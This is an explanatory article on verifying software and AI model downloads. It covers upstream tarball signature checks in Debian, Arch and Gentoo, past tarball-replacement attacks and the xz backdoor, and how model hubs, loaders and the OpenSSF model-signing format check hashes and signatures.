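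Fedora replaced its signing key even though there was no definite evidence of theft. Frields (2008) explains in *Infrastructure report, 2008-08-22 UTC 1200* that Fedora's packages reach users through many outside mirrors, and anyone with the key could have used one of them to spread forged packages. Frields warned that the change might require every Fedora user to take some action, a heavy burden when package verification normally requires none. Red Hat's key was separate and was not part of this change.

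Fedora's staff checked whether anyone had tampered with the packages by comparing the contents of the build system with known source code. They finished on August 18 and found nothing wrong. They couldn't have relied on the signatures, because a signature made on a compromised machine passes the same check as any other. A valid signature shows that someone used the key, but not that the person was entitled to use it or that the package came from the normal build process.

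## Signatures on upstream source tarballs

Apt and dnf check files that a distribution has already built. To build them, a packager first gets the program's source code from upstream, usually by downloading a source tarball. Some projects publish a signature next to the tarball, but the packager may not check it. If someone has replaced the tarball and the packager doesn't notice, the distribution builds the altered code and publishes it like any other package, and every check on the user's computer succeeds.

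Debian's packagers can use a program called uscan to check the signature whenever they download a new version. In March 2021, fewer than 7% of Debian's source packages contained the key that uscan needs for this.

### Setting up the check for one Debian package

A packaging guide from Debian uses GNU hello as its example. The hello project publishes each tarball with a separate signature file:

```
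site=https://ftp.gnu.org/gnu/hello
curl -O $site/hello-2.9.tar.gz.sig
curl -O $site/hello-2.9.tar.gz
gpg --verify hello-2.9.tar.gz.sig hello-2.9.tar.gz
```

The last command fails at first with "public key not found", because nothing on the packager's computer says who may sign hello. The packager has to find the key and decide whether it really belongs to the person who makes the releases. The guide suggests using a key already known from the project's mailing list, or else downloading it from a public keyserver and looking for signatures on it from people the packager trusts. The packager then saves the key inside the Debian package:

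```
gpg --armor --export 80EE4A00 > debian/upstream/signing-key.asc
```

Another file, `debian/watch`, gives the address where new versions appear. For hello it can look like this:

```
version=4
opts="pgpsigurlmangle=s%$%.sig%" \
  https://ftp.gnu.org/gnu/hello/ @PACKAGE@@ANY_VERSION@@ARCHIVE_EXT@
```

With the option in the second line, `uscan` adds ".sig" to the tarball's address to get the signature's address. In the third line, it replaces the words between @ signs with the package's name and general patterns for version numbers and file types. From then on, the packager runs `uscan`, which looks for a newer version, downloads it with its signature, and checks the signature against the stored key. The packager can include the signature file in the upload to Debian, where the packager's own signature covers it and the rest of the upload.

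The hard part is deciding whether to trust the key, which uscan can't do. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian packaging practices?*, Kekäläinen (2025) runs the check on a recent version of xz-utils and gets a good signature from its author, Lasse Collin, but points out that this proves only that some key made a valid signature. If upstream doesn't sign its tarballs, he suggests downloading the tarball again and comparing its hash with that of Debian's copy. This would reveal a change made between the two downloads, but not a tarball that was malicious from the start.

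### The same step in Arch and Gentoo

Arch Linux describes each package in a build recipe called a PKGBUILD. Candau, in *Upstream package sources*, shows the recipe for version 5.6.1 of xz. These are the relevant lines, with the address and hash shortened:

```
validpgpkeys=('3690C240CE51B4670D30AD1C38EE757D69184620'  # Lasse Collin
              '22D465F2B4C173803B20C6DE59FCF207FEA7F445') # Jia Tan
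source=("https://.../xz-${pkgver}.tar.gz"{,.sig})
sha256sums=('2398f4a8e533...' 'SKIP')
```

The build program, makepkg, downloads the tarball and the signature, and stops unless the signature was made with one of the two listed keys. It also compares the tarball's hash with the recorded one, so anyone who rebuilds the package later has to use the same file. "SKIP" means the signature file needs no hash.

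The recipe contains only the keys' fingerprints, so whoever builds the package has to get the keys elsewhere. By 2022, public keyservers had become unreliable enough that McRae (2022), in *RFC*, proposed storing the keys next to the recipe. Version 6.1 of Arch's package manager added a function that lets recipes also check newer kinds of signature, such as Sigstore's.

Gentoo puts upstream keys into separate packages, which a packager can refer to through a feature called verify-sig. According to Sam James, a Gentoo developer, packagers tend to accept the key they find when a program first enters Gentoo. If a different key appears later, they look for a statement from upstream or a signature by the old key, but can't always get one.

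### Christoph Biedl's count

In March 2021 Christoph Biedl, a Debian packager, ran uscan on a package that he knew had a new version. The check failed because the stored keys had expired. Biedl then wrote a script to examine the upstream keys in every Debian source package, and posted the results in *Questioning debian/upstream/signing-key.asc* (2021). The percentages below are calculated from his figures for Debian's main component:

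| Source packages | Number | Share of those with a key | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in main | 32,761 | | 100% |
| With an upstream key | 2,157 | 100% | 6.6% |
| All keys expired | 469 | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| Some keys expired | 306 | 14.2% | 0.9% |
| Key file unreadable | 3 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| No expired keys | 1,379 | 63.9% | 4.2% |

5.1% of the packages had at least one unexpired key, so at most that share was ready for an automatic check of the next release. About 40 more keys were due to expire within three months. In contrib, a small component for free programs that depend on non-free software, 8 of 161 packages had an upstream key.

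These figures are now more than five years old. The question came up again in June 2024, when Salvo Tomaselli asked on a Debian mailing list how many packages had a key for their tarballs, and suggested encouraging upstream authors to sign more. Jonas Smedegaard gave no number in his reply, but said people should sign more carefully, not just more often, since a signature has little value if nobody examined the code first.

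Biedl counted the packages set up for the check, so the figure doesn't show how many packagers verified a tarball. Some packagers verify a tarball by hand without storing the key. Others store a key but download the tarball without uscan, so the check never runs. The total also includes programs that Debian writes itself, which have no separate upstream. Without knowing how many upstream projects sign their releases, we can't say how much of the missing 93% is due to Debian.

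An expired key isn't always a sign of neglect either. Russ Allbery, another Debian developer, pointed out that a stable program may go years without a release, so its key can expire after the last release was signed. He asked how many keys had already expired when upstream signed. Biedl had no exact answer, but after a quick check he reported that keys had very commonly expired before the last upload to Debian. Expiry before an upload is harder to excuse, although an upload may only change the packaging and reuse an old tarball.

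### Why so few packages are set up for it

Nicolas Vigier argued that more packagers would check signatures if checking was easy and took no time. In response, Daniel Kahn Gillmor offered a patch for uscan in May 2013. The check has been easy to run ever since, but someone has to set it up separately for each package and keep it working. Apt's users don't have to do either for Debian's own repository, which largely explains why apt's checks became routine.

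Many upstream authors publish no signatures for packagers to check. Those who do sign use their own keys, so Debian can't rely on a few keys as apt does. The keys also change when a project gets a new release manager. *Remove "upstream" signing-key* (Cascadian, 2024) deleted a stored key in April 2024 because nobody had updated it to match the people making the releases.

According to Biedl, the stored key will work for the next release only if upstream keeps it valid until after that release and doesn't sign with a new key. The Debian packager also has to update the stored copy whenever upstream extends the key's expiry date. Packagers of the zsh command shell discussed these updates in *Expired keys in d/upstream/signing-key.asc* (Shahaf, 2020). One of them wrote a four-line script for the task and wondered why people had to do something so easy to automate by hand.

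Debian's tools have not made up for this. In *How to handle upstream tarbell signature*, a 2017 discussion, one developer believed that nothing in Debian validated a signature file once it was in the source package. Kahn Gillmor admitted that he had renamed signatures to the expected file name without converting them to the matching format, and none of the tools reported a problem. By 2021 dpkg-source, which builds source packages, checked these signatures, but it only printed a warning, which Guillem Jover, who maintains dpkg, considered easy to miss.

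Lintian, Debian's package checker, reports watch files that don't check signatures, but only at the lowest severity, "pedantic". If a package includes a key but no signature, lintian gives a higher-severity warning, according to Debian's *orig-tarball-missing-upstream-signature*. A packager can remove the warning by deleting the key. *UpstreamSignature.pm* (Lechner, 2019) looks for the signature file and some formatting mistakes, but doesn't verify the signature.

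Debian repacks some upstream tarballs to remove files whose licenses don't allow Debian to distribute them. Upstream's signature doesn't match the repacked tarball, so although uscan can check the original download, nobody can repeat the check later using Debian's copy.

### Whether the keys are worth keeping

Biedl considered reporting a bug against every package with an expired key, but doubted it was worth the effort. The discussion that followed was partly about what the stored keys are for.

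Timo Röhling argued that upstream's signature stops mattering once a package is in Debian, because the archive key protects it from then on. Röhling packaged only one program whose upstream signed its releases, and was also that program's author, so checking the signature added nothing. Allbery, who was also checking his own signatures, offered to drop the keys from all his packages if people didn't care about them.

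Paul Wise replied that a program's author may later hand the packaging to someone else, who would then need the key. Jover said the signature also lets people trace Debian's copy back to its authors if upstream disappears or changes an old tarball. Jeremy Stanley, who signs releases and also packages software for Debian, valued the stored key mainly as a record of what the packager had used. If the key changed between two versions, someone could ask why. But Stanley saw little use in verifying the signature again later, since an attacker who could alter Debian's archive would probably target the finished packages that people install.

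There was also a disagreement about expired keys. A signature records when it was made, but that time comes from the signer's computer, so someone who steals an expired key can set the clock back and produce a signature that appears to predate the expiry. Allbery answered that Debian knows when each tarball reached its archive. If the key was still valid on that day, upstream must have signed before it expired. This seems right, and it means an old key can remain useful for old releases. It doesn't help if someone stole the key before it expired, in which case upstream has to revoke it.

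Jover thought that stricter tools would do more good than hundreds of bug reports. He suggested that uscan, dpkg-source, lintian, the upload programs and perhaps the archive itself should refuse a tarball whose signature was made with an expired key. This is the most convincing proposal in the discussion, because the check matters most at upload, when the packager is there to deal with a failure. But it would apply only to packages that already have a key, and if storing a key can only cause trouble, some packagers will decide not to store one.

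### Replaced tarballs

Three well-known attacks show what the check is meant to prevent. Lintian's description names all three: UnrealIRCd, ProFTPD and phpMyAdmin.

UnrealIRCd is a server for online chat. In June 2010 its developers announced in *Some versions of Unreal3.2.8.1.tar.gz contain a backdoor* that someone had replaced the tarball on their mirrors. The back door let an attacker run commands with the permissions of the account running the server. According to Softpedia's *Linux Trojan Hid in Popular IRC Server Software for Months*, the file was replaced in November 2009, and some mirrors copied the new version automatically.

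The project had once signed its releases but stopped because few users were interested. So for seven months there was no signature to check, and the developers apologized for this. However, the April 2009 release announcement had given the MD5 hash of the genuine tarball, and anyone who compared it with the hash of their download would have noticed the difference. After the attack, the project began signing again.

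Arch had packaged the malicious version. Duscheleit (2010), in *unrealircd 3.2.8.1-2 contains trojan / backdoor*, reported that the hash in Arch's recipe matched the malicious tarball. The packager had evidently recorded the hash of whatever the mirror supplied. Such a hash protects against later changes, but if the tarball is already malicious, it ensures that everyone builds the malicious one. Gentoo's mirrors also carried the bad tarball. One Gentoo user reported that Gentoo's recorded hash was still correct, but withdrew the report after finding that the hash came from an old local copy.

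The attack on ProFTPD, a file server, is a clearer case for signatures. In late November 2010, intruders broke into the project's main download server and replaced the source code of version 1.3.3c with an altered copy, which then spread to the mirrors. The project noticed within a few days. It published signatures for its releases, so a packager who checked them would have rejected the altered file.

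phpMyAdmin is a web tool for managing databases. In September 2012, a single SourceForge mirror, in South Korea, served an archive of version 3.5.2.2 with an added back door. The project didn't start signing all its releases until 2015, so here too a packager would have needed the hash, or a second copy from another mirror, to detect the change.

In all three cases an outsider replaced a finished file but could not sign the replacement. A signature check works well against this kind of attack if upstream signs its releases and keeps the key off the download server, and if packagers already have the right key.

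### The xz back door

In the xz attack of 2024, the person who made the malicious tarballs was authorized to sign them. Lasse Collin had designed the xz format with others in the 2000s and maintained the program as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021 and more patches over the following months.

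In spring 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began to complain on the xz mailing list that patches took too long and that the project needed a new maintainer. Their email addresses seem to have been used for nothing else, so the attacker probably invented both people. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited his work on the project, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code without Collin's approval, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published a release for the first time, version 5.4.2.

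The back door was split between xz's git repository and a release tarball. Git, which most projects use to keep their source code, records every change and who made it. On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added compressed files to git that looked like test data but contained the malicious code. The code that used those files was only in the tarball of version 5.6.0, which Jia Tan published the next day.

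Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced what happened when someone built a package from this tarball:

1. The build ran a script generated from build-to-host.m4, a file that was in the tarball but not in git.
2. An added line in that file extracted a hidden script from one of the test files and ran it.
3. The hidden script checked that it was running on 64-bit PC Linux, with the usual compiler, as part of a Debian or rpm package build. Otherwise it did nothing, which made it harder to investigate.
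4. It extracted compiled code from another test file and added it to liblzma, the xz library.

Debian and several other distributions had modified the SSH login server, which made it load liblzma indirectly. Once loaded, the malicious code replaced a function that the server uses to verify RSA signatures at login. This let the attacker run commands on the computer without logging in.

Debian had version 5.6.0 in its unstable branch two days after the release. The malicious code caused errors in a memory-checking tool, and on March 9 Jia Tan released version 5.6.1 to hide them. On March 25 "Hans Jansen", another name with almost no history, asked Debian to update to it. Launchpad's *Change log for xz-utils package in Debian* dates the new version to the evening of March 27 and its removal to the following afternoon. Freund had noticed that SSH logins were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

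Signature checks did not stop the xz backdoor. In *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both malicious tarballs. Debian's xz package had been configured to check upstream's signature since version 5.2.4. Arch's recipe for 5.6.1 accepted two signing keys, one of them Jia Tan's, and the hash in the recipe matched the malicious file. Candau rebuilt the Arch package in January 2026 and got an identical copy, so it also passed the reproducible build check.

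More care with the keys would not have helped either, because every link in the chain of trust was genuine. When a Gentoo user asked how Jia Tan's key had come to be trusted, James replied that Collin had signed it with his own key and had agreed, though under pressure, to Jia Tan becoming release manager.

The signatures did help with the cleanup. Collin could tell people that he had made any tarball signed with his key. Gentoo used the signer's identity to decide which versions to withdraw. It explained on its *xz-utils* page that it had blocked newer releases because a possibly compromised maintainer had signed them, although there was no evidence that they contained malicious code.

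### Would a comparison with git have found it?

Kekäläinen concluded that a careful packager could not, with reasonable effort, have found the back door by comparing the tarball with git, even though part of the attack was only in the tarball.

The main difficulty is that xz's genuine tarballs also differ greatly from git. Xz uses Autotools, an old set of programs that generates build scripts for many kinds of computer, and the developers include the generated scripts in the tarball so that users don't have to generate them. The clean 5.8.1 tarball has a "configure" script of 26,434 lines that isn't in git, and dozens of other extra files, including a genuine build-to-host.m4 of 274 lines. Kekäläinen found only one clue in the malicious version that an expert might have noticed, a serial number of 30 where other packages had 3 or 5.

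Distributions can take the source from git instead of the tarball and regenerate the build scripts. This would have stopped the attack, because the test files were harmless without the code that unpacked them. Arch switched its xz package to git on March 28, before the public announcement.

People disagree about whether this is a general defense. In *New supply-chain security tool* (Bunk, 2024), an exchange from the week after the discovery, the developer kpcyrd called upstream signatures overrated and argued that knowing what is in the code matters more than knowing who supplied it. Adrian Bunk answered that the attacker could just as well have put the last small piece of the back door in git with the rest, and that nobody can realistically defend against a back door that upstream adds on purpose.

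Bunk is right that building from git would not have stopped this attacker, who had already hidden most of the back door there. But the attacker kept the piece that activated it out of git, presumably because people read changes there. Building from git removes a good place to hide malicious code, and it takes a moderate amount of work for most programs.

### Signed tags and Arch's new guidelines

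An author can also sign a Git tag, which is a label, such as "v5.8.1", that marks one state of the source code. The signature covers that state through a chain of hashes, much as the signature on InRelease covers a repository. A signed tag therefore offers the same evidence of origin as a signed tarball, and anyone can also inspect the history of the files it covers.

Uscan can verify signed git tags. In August 2025 Andrew Bower posted a watch file that does this for a small program called sysv-rc-conf. It needs only two settings, `mode=git`, which makes uscan fetch the source from git, and `pgpmode=gittag`, which makes it check the tag's signature. Uscan then makes a tarball from the tagged files. Bower noted that after the packager has imported the source, there seemed to be no way for anyone else to check upstream's tag using what is in Debian.

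Arch has gone further in changing its advice. *Upstream Package Sources* (Runge, 2024) proposed that packagers should prefer sources that people can compare with a project's public history. It said they should generally choose an unsigned source of this kind over a signed tarball that someone made by hand, although this would have seemed less secure before the xz backdoor.

Under the proposal, Arch's packagers should still check signatures where they can, but only if each new signing key is backed by an earlier one. If that chain breaks, they must not update the package until upstream has explained why. The proposal allows exceptions, such as the Linux kernel, whose git history is several gigabytes. It reached its last round of comments in March 2025, according to *RFC Final Comment Period* (Runge, 2025). Candau's conference talk, *Relying on more transparent & trustworthy sources for Arch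 Linux packages*, describes the guidelines as established.

Preferring unsigned sources from git shifts some trust to the site that hosts them, usually GitHub. Someone who took over a project's account there could publish a malicious version without the author's signing key. Unsigned git sources would have been the better choice for xz, but they could be the worse choice against an attack like the one on ProFTPD. A signed git tag is better than either a signed tarball or an unsigned git source.

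### Tag2upload

The tag2upload service lets Debian's packagers upload a package by signing a git tag. Ian Jackson and Sean Whitton designed it in 2019, and it left its test phase in February 2026. LWN's *Debian's tag2upload considered stable* (2026) quotes Whitton as saying that about 95% of uploads succeed. Most failures come from package inconsistencies that older upload methods don't detect.

Before tag2upload, a packager normally created the source package on their own computer, and nothing guaranteed that it matched git. With tag2upload, the packager runs `git debpush`, which signs a tag and sends it to Debian's git server. According to Debian's *tag2upload(5)*, a line in the tag's message marks it as an upload request. The service checks that the signer is allowed to upload the package, builds the source package from git, signs it with its own key and passes it to the archive. It keeps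 the original tag public, so anyone can see who authorized the upload.

The service's log, Debian's *all jobs*, had reached job number 2,527 by late January 2026, including tests and failures. In the log, the service rejected a test package that its developers had corrupted on purpose, with the message "bad signature!". The service also refuses tags more than three days old, which limits replay attacks, as an expiry date does in apt.

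According to the Debian Wiki, tag2upload still couldn't handle packages new to Debian or uploads to the security archive as of November 2026. Packagers can also choose not to use it.

The tag that the service checks comes from the Debian packager, not from upstream. Tag2upload therefore ensures that Debian's source package matches the packager's git repository, but the packager may have imported an upstream tarball into that repository. The wiki advises against this, citing xz. When a packager imports a tarball, any differences from upstream's git end up in one large automatic change that hardly anyone reviews. The advice is controversial in Debian, according to the wiki, and the service accepts imported tarballs. A packager who had imported xz 5.6.0 from its tarball could have uploaded it through tag2upload without breaking any rule.

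### Tarballs that anyone can reproduce

Some projects will keep publishing tarballs, and a few don't use git. For those that do, Bunk suggested a tool that would automatically and reliably check that a tarball matches a signed tag. If upstream's tarball were reproducible, anyone could rebuild it from git and compare the two.

A tool that kpcyrd presented in *auth-tarball-from-git* (2022) already does part of this. It verifies a tarball using a signed git tag while still recording the tarball's hash. It suits archives that git creates directly from a tag, but even these archives' hashes can change, because different versions of git may compress the same files differently. Bunk therefore wanted tools to compare the contents instead.

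Tarballs with generated build scripts are harder to reproduce because a packager needs the same version of Autotools that upstream used. Kekäläinen would prefer projects to stop using Autotools, which would leave fewer generated files to hide code in. That will take many years because so many old programs depend on Autotools.

Debian doesn't yet require any such comparison. In October 2025, Kekäläinen knew of no Debian system that checked whether source tarballs came from upstream. He had found packages whose watch files were wrong, and others whose packagers had made the "upstream" tarball themselves because it was easier than automating the download. None of these cases appeared malicious, but with so many harmless differences, a malicious one would be hard to spot. About 93% of Debian's source packages are in git on Debian's own server, so many of them could be compared with upstream's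 git.

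## What model hubs and loaders check today

Most people download open AI models from a hub such as Hugging Face. They use a loader, a library or program that fetches a model's files and reads them into memory. As of the end of 2026, Hugging Face's library checks the size of a downloaded file but not its hash. Ollama, another popular loader, does compare hashes. No major loader seems to check signatures by default, although some companies sign their models.

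### From a model's name to a file on disk

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, needs only a name:

```
from transformers import AutoModel
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("julien-c/EsperBERTo-small")
```

It leaves the download to a second library, huggingface_hub. Each model on the hub has its own git repository, and the user can ask for a branch, a tag or an exact commit. The default is the branch called main. For each file, these steps follow:

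1. The library builds an address from the model's name, the revision and the file name, such as `/julien-c/EsperBERTo-small/resolve/main/pytorch_model.bin`.
2. It asks the hub for information about the file. The hub replies with the commit that main currently points to, the file's size, a hash called the ETag, and the location of the file.
3. It downloads the file under a temporary name.
4. It compares the number of bytes received with the expected size. If they differ, it stops with the error "Consistency check failed".
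5. It moves the file into a cache, where the ETag becomes the file's name.

The ETag of a large file is its SHA-256 hash. Small files, such as the model's configuration, have a git hash instead, which uses the older SHA-1. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* illustrates the resulting cache (with the hashes shortened here):

```
refs/main                            [hash of the current commit]
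blobs/403450e234d6...                321M
blobs/7cb18dc9bafb...                398
blobs/d7edf6bd2a68...                1.4K
snapshots/2439f60ef33a.../
    README.md          -> blobs/d7edf6bd2a68...
    pytorch_model.bin  -> blobs/403450e234d6...
snapshots/bbc77c8132af.../
    README.md          -> blobs/7cb18dc9bafb...
    pytorch_model.bin  -> blobs/403450e234d6...
```

The library named the 321 MB file with a SHA-256 hash copied from the hub's reply, but never hashed the file itself. An altered file of the same size would get the same name, so the name doesn't show that the file is unaltered.

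Hugging Face now keeps many large files in a storage system called Xet, which splits them into chunks identified by their hashes. A separate program, hf_xet, downloads the chunks and puts the file back together. hf_xet may catch some errors itself, but huggingface_hub doesn't compare the finished file with its SHA-256 hash here either.

The library does contain code for that comparison. If a user downloads a model into a folder that already holds a large file of the same name, and the library has no record of where that file came from, it hashes the existing file and skips the download if the hash matches. It does this to save time, and doesn't check newly downloaded files this way.

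A user can compare the hashes afterwards with the command `hf cache verify`, or with ordinary Linux tools:

```
cd ~/.cache/huggingface/hub/models--julien-c--EsperBERTo-small/blobs
for f in *; do [ ${#f} -eq 64 ] && echo "$f  $f"; done | sha256sum -c
```

The second line picks out the files with 64-digit names and checks that each name is the file's real hash.

### What the missing comparison would catch

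The hash comes from Hugging Face's server, while a large file often comes from a content delivery network, a set of servers that another company runs. According to Hugging Face's *Downloading files*, the network stores each file under its hash, so it can't deliver an outdated copy by mistake. A fault or an intruder could still make the network deliver the wrong bytes. With Fedora's metalink, the hash and the file also come from different places, but dnf checks what it downloads against the hash and huggingface_hub doesn't.

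Comparing a downloaded file with its published hash would not help someone who uses a mirror of the hub. Setting the variable HF_ENDPOINT sends every request to a different site, which then supplies both the file and the hash. A dishonest mirror could send an altered file with a matching hash, and only a signature or a hash from another source would reveal the change.

Requesting an exact commit protects against a publisher who later changes the main branch, but only if the server is honest. A commit hash covers every file in a git repository through a chain of hashes, so in principle it could verify the whole model. But huggingface_hub uses it only as a label. It doesn't recompute the chain or check that the commit in the server's reply is the one the user requested. Downloading the model with git and Git LFS, its extension for large files, is safer in this respect because both programs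 hash what they receive.

The library is also vulnerable to freeze attacks. If it can't reach the hub, it loads the version of main that it last downloaded, normally without a warning. This is convenient offline, but someone who blocks the connection can keep a computer on an old version of a model.

### Ollama, vLLM and smaller clients

Ollama, which runs models on personal computers, works more like apt. It first downloads a manifest, a short file that lists the SHA-256 hash of each part of the model. It then downloads the parts, prints "verifying sha256 digest" and checks each new part against its listed hash. If a hash doesn't match, Ollama deletes the file and reports that the user must download it again.

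Ollama's manifest isn't signed, so Ollama depends on HTTPS and on the server that sent it. Before version 0.1.34, Ollama didn't check the format of the hashes in the manifest, so a malicious server could put a file path in place of a hash and make Ollama write outside its own directory (CVE-2024-37032).

vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once, normally downloads from Hugging Face through huggingface_hub and so makes the same checks as transformers. Independent clients vary. *hf-fetch-model 0.9.3*, written in Rust, includes a function that compares a file's SHA-256 with the hub's value and returns an error if they differ. In *HfHub.Download*, a client for the Elixir language, the option `verify_checksum` does this, but it is off by default.

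### Intact, authentic and safe to open

A download can arrive undamaged and still come from an impostor, and a genuine file can still run harmful code. The common protections deal with different parts of this:

| Protection | Did the bytes arrive intact? | Who published them? | Can the file run code when opened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Yes, for the journey from the server | Shows only which site sent them | No help |
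| Content hash | Yes, if the client compares it | No help | No help |
| Signed commit | Yes, if the client checks the signature and the hashes | Shows whose key signed | No help |
| Malware scan | No help | No help | Finds some dangerous files |
| Safetensors | No help | No help | No, for the weights file |

Even when a client checks a file's hash, a match can't show that the file was the right one to begin with. Nesbitt makes this point in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026), and Arch's copy of UnrealIRCd is an example.

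Hugging Face lets publishers sign their git commits with OpenPGP keys, and its website marks commits whose signatures it has verified. But huggingface_hub downloads individual files without the signed commit, so it has no signature to check. For most users, the only sign of who published a model is the account name, and anyone who steals an access token for the account can publish under that name.

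Whether a file can run code depends on its format. Many older models use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file can name a function for Python to call while it is loading. This harmless example prints a message:

```
import pickle

class Demo:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("this ran while the file was loading",))

pickle.loads(pickle.dumps(Demo()))
```

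A malicious file would call a more harmful function than `print`. Hugging Face scans uploads for viruses and lists the functions that a pickle file refers to, which catches many crude attacks. But the download code doesn't check the scan result, so it will fetch a file that the website marks as unsafe.

Safetensors removes the problem for the weights, the numbers that make up most of a model. The file lists the arrays' names, types, sizes and positions, followed by the numbers. The format has no way to specify a function call. Transformers loads the safetensors version by default when a publisher offers both safetensors and pickle files. PyTorch, the library it runs on, has by default restricted what a pickle file can do since version 2.6. Before version 0.7.0, vLLM opened pickle files without PyTorch's restriction, so a malicious model could run code on the server (CVE-2025-24357).

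The safetensors format covers only the weights file. Some repositories also contain Python programs, which transformers runs if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The format also does not verify that the weights are the ones the publisher trained. Someone could replace a model with a version that gives subtly bad answers, and the new file could still be valid safetensors.

### A signed list of a model's files

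OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for showing who published a model. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released it in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a separate signature file that lists every file in the model with its hash, and one signature over the whole list. With invented hashes, its contents amount to this:

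```
config.json          3b9e...
tokenizer.json       0c77...
model.safetensors    a41f...
[signature on the lines above]
```

This works like apt's InRelease, but with one less level because the signed list names the model files directly. It works with any file format, and the publisher doesn't have to change the model because the signature is in a separate file. However, the signature covers only one model, while InRelease covers a whole distribution.

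The publisher can sign with a bare key, with a certificate from a company's own authority, or through Sigstore. Sigstore is a free service that lets people sign with an online account, such as one from Google, GitHub or Microsoft, so they don't have to look after a long-lived key. Signing works like this:

1. The publisher logs in, and the signing tool creates a temporary key pair.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that links the temporary public key to the publisher's account. It is valid for about ten minutes.
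3. The tool signs the list of hashes and discards the private key.
4. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature. Entries can be added but not removed.

Sigstore's log lets a verifier confirm, even years later, that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains the roles of Fulcio and Rekor in checking a model. The log also makes it hard to secretly sign a special version for one victim, which is one reason Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default. But someone has to read the log to catch such a signature. *rh model signing*, the documentation for Red Hat's preview edition of the tool, advises publishers to watch for signatures in their name that they didn't make, and notes that Sigstore is still developing a program to do this.

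Replacing long-lived signing keys with accounts shifts the risk from stolen keys to stolen logins. A stolen login token should allow signing for only a few minutes, but Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore's handling of one type of key that turned a single stolen token into permanent signing access.

### Checking a model by hand

The tool, model-signing, has one command for signing and another for checking. These follow the documentation for version 1.1.1:

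```
pip install model-signing

model_signing sign bert-base-uncased --signature model.sig

model_signing verify bert-base-uncased --signature model.sig \
    --identity "name@example.com" \
    --identity_provider "https://accounts.google.com"
```

The verify command first checks the signature on the list. It then hashes the model's files again and compares them with the list, so it catches both a forged list and a changed file.

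To verify a model, the user has to supply the signer's expected identity. Otherwise, an attacker could alter the model, sign it with their own account and produce a valid signature. The tool has a default signing method, but for verification, according to Red Hat, "there are no sensible defaults that can be used". The tool has no way to determine who should have signed a given model. Apt has the same need, but Debian meets it by installing the archive key along with apt.

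Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still classes the software as alpha. Red Hat's edition is a "tech preview", and PyPI (2026), the Python package index, dates its version 1.0.1 to April 2026. Red Hat's edition can also sign models packaged as container images and attach the signature to the registry that stores them.

### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest. It signs every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. The catalog's website marks these models with a "Signed Models" badge, and an NVIDIA command lists which models have a signed version. NVIDIA uses the same signing format for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents (*Verify Signed Agent Skills*).

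NIM, NVIDIA's own software for running models, automatically compares checksums of the files it downloads but doesn't check these signatures by default. To check the signature, the user has to install two tools, find the right model version and run the verification separately. NVIDIA describes this as complementary to the automatic check, which is fair, but probably only cautious organizations will do it.

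IBM signs its Granite models under the identity granite.preview@ibm.com and calls the feature experimental. Its instructions ask users to download the complete git repository, including the large files, and make sure that no file has been added, removed or changed. An ordinary transformers download would probably fail this check because it includes only the files transformers needs. IBM's page also tells users to install version 1.0.1 of the verification tool, but the command below installs 1.1.1. Many more people would notice this small mistake if loaders ran the check themselves.

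HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, lists Google's Kaggle alongside NGC as a hub that is adopting it. In April 2025, Google announced plans to build the signing library into the upload process for model hubs. That would produce more signatures but might not lead to more checking, since nearly all packages on Maven Central are signed and almost nobody checks the signatures. Nobody seems to have counted how many models are signed or how many downloads lead to a signature check.

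### Whether the P-256 withdrawal matters here

Both editions of the signing tool use P-256, the elliptic curve that browser makers and apt's developers began dropping in December 2026, in their example of signing with a key. It appears in the command under its other name, prime256v1. The tool also accepts P-384 and P-521, so a publisher can make a stronger key by changing one word:

```
openssl ecparam -name secp384r1 -genkey -noout -out key.priv
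```

The publisher then has to sign every model again and get the new public key to everyone who has the old one.

Sigstore is harder to judge because its parts use different kinds of keys. Its public certificate authority uses P-384, but its original log uses P-256, as do the temporary keys from its Python client, on which the signing tool is built. A newer version of the log uses Ed25519, which the NSA notice quoted by Garrett also flags.

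Suppose an attacker could work out a P-256 private key from the public one. Past certificates are in the public log, so the attacker could take a company's old certificate, recover its temporary private key and sign a malicious model. The certificate would have expired long ago, so the attacker would also have to forge the log's record of when the signature was made. If the log's key is also P-256, the attacker could recover it the same way. The stronger certificate authority wouldn't help, because the certificate is genuine.

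This is hypothetical, since nobody has published an attack. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, infers from Chrome's choice of targets that an attack would be expensive. Hurst also argues that keys are more worth attacking the longer they stay in use and the more they sign. By that test, the log's key is a much better target than any one publisher's temporary key.

The browsers' deadlines don't force Sigstore to change. Mozilla is dropping P-256 along with Google, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), but Hurst explains that Chrome's rule applies only to certificate authorities that the public web trusts. Sigstore's certificate authority is separate. Sigstore's clients receive new trusted keys through The Update Framework, so it could replace the log's key without asking users to do anything. It doesn't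 seem to have announced a date. For now the withdrawal of P-256 affects few people, because few check model signatures.

### How far the comparison with early apt goes

Ollama checks downloads against unsigned SHA-256 hashes, much as apt did with MD5 hashes before version 0.6. Transformers checks less, since it receives hashes but doesn't compare them with the files it downloads. With both Ollama and Transformers, whoever controls the server can change a file and its hash together, as the operator of a Debian mirror could in 2002.

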